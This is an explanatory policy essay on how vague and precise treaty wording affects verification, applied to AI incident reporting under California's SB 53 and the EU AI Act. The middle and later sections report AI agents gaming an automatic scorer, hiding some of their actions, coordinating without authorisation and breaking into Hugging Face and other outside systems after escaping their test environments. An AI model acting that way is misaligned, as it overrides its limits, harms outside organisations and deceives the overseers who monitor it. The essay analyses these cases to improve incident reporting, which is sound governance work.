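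### Why vague wording gives a state a defence

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) think precision matters more in agreements between states than in domestic law, because few international agreements have a court to settle what vague words mean, and no legislature can correct a self-serving interpretation. Their paper, *The Concept of Legalization*, compares agreements by how binding and precise they are and how much authority they give to third parties. It rates the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as highly binding and precise, but low on third-party authority.

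They allow that a precise rule can be less strict than a vague standard. In their example, people who normally drive at 50 miles per hour might slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly" but not for a speed limit of 55. Likewise, a nervous general staff could report more if told to report "anything that might alarm the other side" than if given a list.

Lists are useful even when no state is trying to cheat. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom set out to break their treaties, and that ambiguous language is one of the main reasons they appear to. In their account, an accused state can defend itself by arguing that its interpretation was reasonable, and if the others accept this, it has not committed a violation. Two honest governments can disagree within the "zone of ambiguity" between what a treaty clearly allows and what it clearly forbids.

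Even governments that are probably dishonest want to be able to defend their conduct. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, point out that while North Korea was refusing nuclear inspectors access, it kept offering excuses and claimed to be complying fully.

The Soviet Union's radars show how a vague rule can leave compliance open to dispute even when the facts are clear. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the "periphery" of each country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. American satellites could see where they were, but the two sides could still dispute whether 400 kilometres inside such a large country counted as the periphery. A limit of, say, 100 kilometres would have settled the question when the first radar went up. The United States did not object, and some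 observers thought that this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes consider Krasnoyarsk the only indisputable case among the arms control violations that the United States alleged each year.

The United States also took advantage of ambiguity. In the 1970s it put opaque shelters over missile silos while workers modified the silos, although it had promised not to use "deliberate concealment" that hindered verification. The shelters gave protection from bad weather, so people could disagree about whether they counted as deliberate concealment. The next treaty, SALT II, prohibited such shelters over silos, in effect adding an item to the list.

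Detailed treaties also have drawbacks. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground has five articles and fits on two or three pages, whereas Chayes and Chayes compare START to a telephone book. They warn that precise texts create loopholes and can become so complicated that only a few experts understand them. The United States accepted these drawbacks in START because it wanted to leave the Soviet Union less room for interpretation.

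### Precision is worth little if nobody can look

After 2023, New START still set a precise limit of 1,550 warheads, but the United States no longer received declarations or carried out on-site inspections, which satellites could not replace. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department could say with high confidence only that Russia had not gone far above the limit. It concluded that Russia was probably close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may at times have exceeded the limit slightly.

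American tests of missile defences in the 1980s had the same problem. The 1972 treaty banned tests of space-based "components" of a missile defence. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against detailed internal rules and approved devices for reasons such as being too weak to work as real components. But the rules were classified, and outsiders could not necessarily tell how powerful a device was. Chayes and Chayes accept that the lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted the same assurances about Soviet tests.

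The law professor Kal Raustiala denies that precision is an advantage in itself. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), he leaves it out of a comparison of how agreements differ, because its importance depends so much on who reviews what states do. Vague words may work well if an institution can develop the standard over time. In *Information and International Agreements* (2010), Raustiala describes review arrangements that vary enormously. Some agreements create intrusive monitoring, while others use self-reporting, which is often unreliable. If a treaty has only self-reporting, a dishonest government may just use a long, precise list to decide what to leave out of its reports.

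The radars, the missile defence tests and the 1983 false alarm can be set side by side:

| | The other side could observe the facts | The other side could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise wording** | Warheads on an inspected missile: a wrong number was evidence of a breach | The 1,550 limit after 2023, or secret limits on missile defence tests: nobody else could tell |
| **General wording** | Radars 400 km from the border: the facts were clear but the breach was arguable | The false alarm of 1983: nobody else knew there was anything to argue about |

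Only the top left cell is of much use to another state. Moving there from the bottom left requires better drafting, while moving from the top right requires inspectors or better sensors, which a change in wording cannot replace.

Drafters can sometimes choose a cruder rule because it is easier to observe. Under START, each launcher counted as a fixed number of warheads, whatever it carried. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that a count of launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the true number. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles, which was more accurate but required on-site inspections. When inspections stopped, the more accurate rule lost most of its value, whereas states could still have counted silos by satellite.

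### A list for inspectors and a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses both a list and a general test, for different purposes. The general test defines the ban, which covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, such as industry, farming or medicine. The type and amount must also suit the permitted purpose. The ban therefore covers chlorine in a bomb but not chlorine in a tank at a waterworks.

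This test would be nearly useless to an inspector on a routine visit, because thousands of factories store something poisonous and nobody can see what their owners intend. An annex therefore lists chemicals in three schedules. The first contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. The second includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. The third includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that the plastics industry now uses in huge quantities. States must declare plants that handle more than a certain amount of a listed chemical, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect many of them.

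Suppose an ink factory declares that it used 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. Inspectors check its delivery records, storage tanks and ink sales. If they find that 60 tonnes arrived, they can establish that the declaration needs explaining without knowing what anyone intended. The other 20 tonnes may have been made into mustard gas or leaked from a tank, or someone may have made an arithmetic error.

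The general ban also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's schedules. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family that was not then on any schedule. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, even though no plant had to declare it as a scheduled chemical. Member states added Novichoks to the first schedule the following year. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, whoever developed the Novichoks would have evaded the treaty by inventing new ones.

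Chlorine is still not on the schedules, presumably because it is too common to be worth tracking. But in 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights after OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The investigators had witnesses, samples and the remains of munitions. A state can therefore face consequences under a general test if the event leaves evidence and someone other than the accused government assesses it. The United States had resisted giving that role to an international body. According to Dorn and Scott, it insisted during the negotiations that members should not vote on whether a state was complying.

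Lists can also lead inspectors to look only where they are told. Dorn and Scott note that routine inspections may miss facilities that a state does not declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not search undeclared ones, and Iraq acquired and stored about 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium. To fill this gap, the chemical convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

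Unlike the mixed triggers for disease and nuclear accidents, the list covers activity that is not an emergency, such as an ink factory's use of thiodiglycol. This gives inspectors a record of ordinary activity to compare with what they find. An AI agreement could likewise require routine declarations, for example of where developers keep their most capable models, alongside a general duty to warn of emergencies.

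### Stolen weights, a runaway agent and a result in a laboratory

A list of AI emergencies helps verification only if the listed events leave traces that another state can see, either from outside or through inspections the reporting state has accepted. The three kinds of AI emergency considered here differ a great deal in how visible their traces are to other states.

The theft of model weights leaves few such traces. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft the way it would reveal a missing missile or drum of uranium. The developer's logs may record the copying, but they are inside the company. If a foreign government ordered the theft, it already knows what happened and is unlikely to complain that nobody warned it. Another country might later notice a suspiciously similar model, but someone could have produced it by training on the original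 model's answers.

An entry such as "weights have left the developer's computers without permission" is therefore precise but very hard to check from outside. Inspectors would need the logs and a declaration of how many copies exist and where. Developers would have good reason to object, because the declaration would also help a thief. The entry is still useful without inspectors. If an employee or a court case reveals the theft two years later, the government cannot say that it considered the loss too minor to report.

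An AI agent that attacks foreign computers is much easier to observe, because the victims have some of the evidence. A hospital's logs may show when the agent got in, which files it opened and which network addresses it used, but they may not show whose agent it was, particularly if it ran on rented servers in a third country. Similarly, European laboratories could measure the ruthenium cloud very well but could not trace it to a specific building with certainty.

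A list of reportable events becomes useful once someone traces an agent to its developer, perhaps through the server company's billing records. If the agreement requires notice within 24 hours of learning that an agent has entered foreign computers without permission, investigators can compare the time of the developer's first internal alert with the time of the notice. If the agreement used a general test instead, the government could say that it had expected little harm. States could also require developers' agents to carry unique identifiers, as New START did for missiles and bombers, though an agent that was trying to hide might remove its own.

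Verification may matter less if the agent attacks a rival's military networks. The attack could look deliberate, so the agent's home government would have the same reason as the Soviet Union in 1986 to explain itself quickly.

A dangerous result inside a laboratory leaves no trace abroad. Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a pathogen. The only evidence might be a file of test results and the memories of a few employees. Drafters could write a precise entry, such as a score above 80% on a specified test, but other states would have trouble verifying whether a model had met it, as the United States did with New START's 1,550-warhead limit after 2023. The company could also avoid having to report by not running the test.

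Once the model was released, another government could run the test itself. A score of 85% with no earlier notice would be suspicious but not conclusive, because people often find ways to get better results from a model after its release.

For unreleased models, drafters could require an event that other states can observe, much as START counted launchers. For example, each developer might have to report its score on a fixed test every six months, whatever the result. Other states would notice a missing report on the day it was due, but they would need access to the model to find out whether a reported score was false.

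## The 2026 Hugging Face breach under Californian and European law

California and the European Union already require AI companies to report some dangerous events to a public authority. These laws bind companies rather than states, but they matter to any agreement between states because a government can warn others only about events it knows of. The first serious case under both laws came in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Californian officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, but OpenAI did report it in Europe.

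### What happened

On 8 July OpenAI began a large test of how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public the next day, and an internal model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safety filters and meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

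Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer into passing them, and less to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

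The investigators read over a thousand transcripts, but they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their account is therefore much stronger on what the agents did than on what the company knew and when.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage seems to have been limited.

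### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises three of the four kinds of incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) quotes the fourth, which concerns deception, and applies all four to the breach.

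| Kind of incident | Further condition | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

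For all four, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, according to the text of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If an escaped agent was about to cut the power to a hospital and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer.

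Only the fourth kind of incident could have covered the breach. It requires, among other things, that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood investigators partly answered this a month later. They found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. However, when agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automatic scorer, never about fooling people. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that test-scoring software is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

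The deception must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exemption probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company. KQED read the exemption more broadly than its wording supports, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The exemption appears only in the deception category, so an escape that killed someone would be reportable whatever the test was for.

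Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and a breach with no injuries falls far short of one that kills 50 people. On the other hand, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on an attack that they recognised as wrong, which may be better evidence of catastrophic risk than anything known before July. The developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer, has to weigh these arguments itself.

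At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported this in September, along with a comment from the office that the law was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. The office did not say in either statement which element was missing. For three of the categories, it must have been death, injury or damage on a huge scale. For deception, it was most likely the increase in catastrophic risk, though the officials may also have doubted that the agents deceived OpenAI at all.

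This is roughly how Kaplow expected standards to become clearer. Officials applied vague words to a real event, and other companies could learn from the result. But those companies could conclude that an attack by 700 agents on another company need not be reported. Because the officials gave no reasons, a developer with a slightly worse incident still cannot tell where the threshold is. WHO's emergency committees left health ministries with the same difficulty.

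California's legislators had considered a wider duty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". If the law had covered "loss of control" without requiring death or injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report, because its agents had spent several days communicating and attacking without its permission. Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to define, but this would have been a fairly easy case.

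The computing threshold might also have put the breach outside SB 53. The internal model did most of the damage, and there are no public data on whether its training took more than 10^26 operations. If it did not, the model was not a frontier model under that law, regardless of what its agents did. The earlier example of stolen weights also depends on this threshold.

### A shorter deadline for the same events

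New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It would not have helped here because, as Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*, it takes effect only at the beginning of 2027 and defines a critical safety incident in essentially the same way as SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 has the same starting date, deadline and definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly qualified as a critical safety incident.

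If the breach had been reportable, the difference between the deadlines could have mattered. The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers on 11 July, and OpenAI made its public statement ten days later, within California's 15 days even counting from the attack itself. Under a 72-hour deadline, compliance could have depended on exactly when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Fifteen days is also far too long for a warning between states about an attack that is still spreading. Three states have laws that set a precise deadline for reporting, but almost no incident has met the conditions that trigger it.

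### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but it is hard to establish whether the law required it to.

Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for complete AI systems, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added duties for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from a research institute on law and AI, sets out the four results that make an incident serious:

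- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach. In this part of the Act, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

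The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, serious incidents include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks. LawAI argues that a model can be the attacker as well as the target, because the guidelines also mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, supports the broad reading. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly. They have five days to make an initial report, and two days if the incident is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court, but only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, and it has announced that it will follow its own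 interpretation.

The Act also may not cover the incident, because it applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the model behind most of the attack was internal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, came out on 9 July, a day after the test began and two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act. If so, a useful report would have to include the internal model, since it carried out most of the attack. If the test had started a few weeks earlier and used only the internal model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

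So OpenAI probably had to report the breach under the Commission's interpretation of the Act and the Code it had signed, but probably not under the Act's literal words. No court has decided which reading is correct. OpenAI reported the breach even though it had a respectable legal argument for not doing so and was unlikely to be penalised for staying silent. These duties had applied since 2025, as Tech Policy Press explains, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

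In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article on the news site Euractiv, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about this. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach, under the same definition. Perhaps it honestly considered the RubyGems incident less serious. But Hugging Face had already made its breach public, so reporting it to the AI Office revealed very little.

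In October, after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a model that had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives this account, relaying a report by Euronews. The AI Office can therefore question companies much as WHO questions a health ministry about an outbreak in the news, but both must first hear about the event from somebody.

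### Did the standard work and the rule fail?

It is tempting to conclude that California's list missed the breach and Europe's vague word "serious" caught it. Three things are wrong with this.

The two laws do not divide neatly into a rule and a standard. California's deception category is full of open-ended words, yet it did not cover the breach, and neither did the state's other categories. Europe's definition starts from a list of results, none of which clearly fits the breach. If the European duty did cover it, that was because the guidelines list cyberattacks as an example. The list is not binding, but it works like the government study in Kaplow's discussion of hazardous substances.

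The European report is also weak evidence about the wording, because OpenAI was reporting an incident that was already public and that Californian politicians, journalists and the victim were asking about. An incident that the company could have kept quiet would be a better test of a general trigger, and the RubyGems case is closer to that. It suggests that a company may leave such an incident unreported when the definition leaves room for doubt, though the evidence is only two incidents at one company.

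The third problem is that a different list would have worked. Suppose SB 53 had included this entry:

> An AI agent has entered computers outside its developer's network without permission.

An engineer could have applied this as soon as OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, without deciding whether the agents had been deceptive or whether catastrophe had become more likely. The breach was also foreseeable. Researchers had warned for years that models might escape their test environments, and SB 53 already mentioned loss of control. The law didn't cover the breach because it didn't require the developer to report until someone was hurt.

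Arnold and Llerena make a related criticism of the harm conditions. Governments and the public would usually learn about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage without a special report, so a law that requires reports only after such harm provides little new information. The same goes for conditions that nobody can judge without an investigation, such as whether an agent's behaviour amounted to deception, because a reporting law should help to start that investigation.

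A better argument against lists is that legislators may be unable to pass a good one. A company can see from each entry what it will have to disclose, and can lobby against that entry. KQED reports that SB 53 became law only after its supporters softened it in response to industry opposition. A phrase like "serious incident" gives opponents less to attack, and a regulator can interpret it broadly afterwards, as the Commission did. The drafters of the nuclear convention faced a similar difficulty with weapons accidents, and reached agreement through a vague clause when an explicit entry would have prevented it. If negotiation reliably shortens lists, the fact that a longer one would have caught the breach is a weak argument for using them.

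That argument is strongest when a regulator can interpret the vague phrase and insist on its interpretation. The Commission has that power over OpenAI, but no body would have it over the United States or China under an ordinary treaty.

### Proposals to change what companies must report

The research group GovAI responded to the breach with a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* has seven recommendations:

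1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
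7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Only the first two change the notification trigger. Including evaluation and internal use would have removed the uncertainty in European law about models that are not on the market. It would have made no difference by itself in California, because the harm conditions apply wherever the model is running.

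Near misses are harder to define, because whether an event could have caused harm is a matter of judgement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, but notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. An agent that tries once to enter a system, is blocked and gives up might have done harm if the system had been left open, and a large developer may see this every day. A duty to report near misses therefore relies on a general test unless the law also lists the events that count. Including near misses would widen the reporting duty considerably, but a company could still withhold a report by deciding that the event could not have caused harm.

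The safe harbour addresses the reluctance to report rather than the wording of the rule. LawAI notes that aviation already protects people who report incidents, and suggests a milder European version in which the AI Office treats companies that report everything as acting in good faith. If reporting is less damaging to a company, it has less reason to read a vague trigger narrowly, so a safe harbour might reduce withholding as much as a clearer text would. A safe harbour between states would be harder to arrange, because no authority can promise that a rival will not exploit an embarrassing report.

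LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 are closer to a rule. They would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- someone gains access to, changes or takes the weights of an unreleased model without permission;
- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

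LawAI prefers these because they are observable. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified as both a circumvention of controls and a cyberattack. The proposal would also attach the duty to the developer rather than to models above 10^26 operations, which would cover the internal model that may have been below that threshold. It would require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a company that doesn't check its logs won't find incidents to report.

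In addition to the list, LawAI would require developers to report near misses and anything else they *believe* is important for public safety, public health or national security. A company knows its own opinion, so it would not have to guess how a court will later interpret the law. But a company that stayed silent could say it had thought the event unimportant, and only an internal email or a former employee could prove otherwise. This weakness is probably acceptable in an addition to a good list, because the company would use its judgement only for events the list does not cover. On its own, the developer's belief would be the weakest trigger considered so far.

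Arnold and Llerena suggest another way to make a broad reporting duty tolerable. When a full report would interfere with stopping the incident, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. It could also report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. A simple notice takes little work to write, so there is less need to require one only for disasters.

California's governor announced recommendations in November to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). There is still no clear federal duty to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October, after learning that an Anthropic model had filed visa applications during a test, a White House task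 force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a process.

### How often agents get out

If breaches like this one are rare and all different, writing a special entry for them may be a waste of effort. Between July and November 2026, however, the public learned of at least nine episodes in which agents acted on outside systems that they were not supposed to touch:

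| Developer | When | What the agents did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | Flooded RubyGems with packages | LawAI |
| OpenAI | May | Hijacked a German website | Mission Local |
| OpenAI | June | Breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | Fischer and Presta |
| OpenAI | Disclosed in July | Escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | KQED |
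| OpenAI | July | Broke into Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| Anthropic | May and August | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website | Hoefer |
| Anthropic | Summer | Entered the systems of three organisations | Bot Mutiny |
| Meta | Disclosed by September | Entered outside organisations' systems | Mission Local |
| Google | Disclosed by November | Hacked three companies during another laboratory's test | Fischer and Presta |

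There may be a tenth case, depending on the definitions used. In April a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet. An entry that exempts tests "designed to elicit" an escape might or might not cover this additional step.

The true number is almost certainly higher than nine. The nine are the cases that companies disclosed, victims noticed or journalists uncovered, and nobody had a clear legal duty to reveal most of them. Google told the public about the Gemini attacks nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. The Californian government refers to "dozens" of recent escapes in which models exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It was arguing for new powers and may have been counting individual test runs, but its figure isn't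 implausible.

Nine cases in under five months is about two a month. At that rate, it would take little more than six months for escapes to reach the dozen occurrences that Kaplow thought might justify a rule. They would pass the break-even point of 20 screening decisions in less than a year, compared with the ten years allowed in the invented example earlier. The rate may fall if developers improve their test environments or rise as they run more agents, but it would have to fall a great deal to change the answer.

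To count as frequent in Kaplow's sense, events must also be similar enough to treat in the same way. These nine range from a botched visa form to a coordinated attack by 700 agents. Still, an entry for agents that enter outside computers without permission clearly covers six of them, which affected at least ten organisations. The RubyGems case is arguable because anyone may upload a package there. The entry does not cover the visa applications or the GitHub post, but a foreign government probably does not need to hear about either urgently. A broader entry for any escape from a test environment would cover more cases, but it would also produce notices about agents that only reached a web page.

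Neither wording settles who must report in Google's case, because another laboratory was running the test when Gemini broke into three companies. The law would have to specify whether the duty falls on that laboratory or on Google. If the two are in different countries, a treaty would have to specify which government must report.

None of the nine was clearly an international emergency, so a list that includes them will mostly produce reports of lesser events. Recipients should be able to handle two brief notices a month, given that WHO verifies about 35 new disease events a month. The notices would also give them practice, and a record of ordinary incidents that would make a worse one easier to recognize.

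### Beginning with principles and adding rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments begin regulating frontier AI with broad principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as they learn what works. Their reasons are close to Kaplow's. Specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but when the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are new, the rules a regulator chooses are likely to be wrong and to go out of date. Until specific rules are in place, they argued, the regulator should closely supervise how companies apply the principles and quickly build its own expertise.

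California's experience supports the proposal less than it first seems to. Legislators wrote specific categories in 2025, and the first major incident fell between them. But one category would probably have worked if legislators had not added a harm condition to it, so inexperience does not explain much of the failure. The European experience supports a different part of the proposal. A broad term was useful there largely because the Commission had published an interpretation. It would be more useful still if the AI Office could question companies from the start, because without that supervision each company decides for itself what a principle means.

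The proposal is also mainly about safety measures, and the case for starting with principles is weaker for reporting. A developer may know better than any official how to make a model safe, so it makes sense to give it some freedom in how it does so. Companies don't need the same freedom to decide which incidents to report. Regulators also depend on incident reports to learn which rules to write. If a vague trigger lets companies withhold those reports, companies may improve their own practices while the government learns very little.

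It is probably time to add a rule for escapes from test environments. They recur, engineers can recognise them, and the main facts do not depend on a theory of catastrophic risk. A general standard is still better for a model that helps someone make a pathogen or manipulates its own developer over several months, because there are few such cases to learn from. The type-by-type calculation supports the same mix of rules and standards, and the rule for escapes can be narrowed or removed later if they turn out to be harmless.

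How quickly a list can change matters almost as much as what is on it. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), but changing the definition, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach, still takes a new law. On 1 December 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom said that four legislators had drafted AI safety bills and that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare for them. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

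LawAI would avoid this delay by letting the Office of Emergency Services add kinds of incident by regulation, but that is quicker only if the agency acts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. States drafting a treaty could reduce that risk by agreeing on a first list of incidents at signature and letting a technical body extend it, with a deadline for each review.

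## Ten AI incidents run through one set of escalation criteria

Before states sign a first list of reportable incidents, somebody could test it on past incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The possible outcomes were "escalate", meaning governments have to coordinate a response; "alert", meaning other governments or developers should receive information or help; and "discard", meaning no international action is needed.

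### The eight criteria

Assessors take the criteria in order and stop once one of them settles the result:

| Criterion | What assessors have to decide | Closer to a rule or a standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Whether an AI system helped to cause the incident, and how sure they are | Standard |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes the area, such as military use | Rule |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether an AI gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a dangerous model's weights got out, or a developer cannot confirm that it is able to stop a system | Rule, with some vague words |
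| 4. Pattern | Whether the incident shares a root cause with another in the last 30, 60 or 90 days | Rule for the dates, standard for the cause |
| 5. Severity | Whether harm of any one type has reached level 4 on a five-level scale | Rule for tangible harm, standard for the rest |
| 6. Spread | Whether harm has occurred in two or more countries, or stopping it requires action abroad | Rule for the first half, standard for the second |
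| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country has consequences for others | Standard |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided incident would have reached level 4 and could happen elsewhere | Standard |

Criterion 3 lists specific triggers, modelled on the health regulations' always-notify list, and applies even if nobody has been harmed. Its entries are less exact than "smallpox", because a laboratory can test for smallpox but there is no agreed test for "expert-level" help.

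The time limit in criterion 4 depends on the kind of cause. It is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or training data, 60 for similar uses, such as companion chatbots, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models, such as flattering users. Assessors then rate the group's combined harm.

Criterion 7 relies on judgement, even though it uses a number. Gomez and colleagues define *D*, which runs from 0 to 1, as the share of the change since the incident that nobody can undo. Assessors estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring data and models, and restoring society, including public trust. They begin with the worst case that fits the first reports. Nobody has a procedure for deciding whether the loss of public trust is 0.2 or 0.6, but the flowchart only requires *D* to be above zero. Almost any privacy breach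 meets that requirement, since nobody can make a leaked email secret again. The result then depends on the assessors' judgement of whether the damage has consequences abroad.

As with the disease and nuclear triggers, it matters whether the conditions are joined by "and" or "or". Gomez and colleagues say in one place that escalation requires both level 4 severity and spread across borders, but in their flowchart either is enough. The flowchart version is very broad because criterion 6 has no minimum severity. If a chatbot gave bad refund advice to one customer in France and another in Belgium, and both lost money, the case would escalate.

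### The results

Gomez and colleagues took most of their cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press reports. They chose cases to cover the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control), along with newer problems such as groups of interacting agents.

| Case | Result | Deciding criterion |
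|---|---|---|
| 1. State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Severity |
| 2. Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Spread |
| 3. Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| 4. Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Spread |
| 5. AI agent that publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
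| 6. Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Cause |
| 7. Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Scope |
| 8. School shooting by a user whose ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had flagged | Discard | Cause |
| 9. Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Severity |
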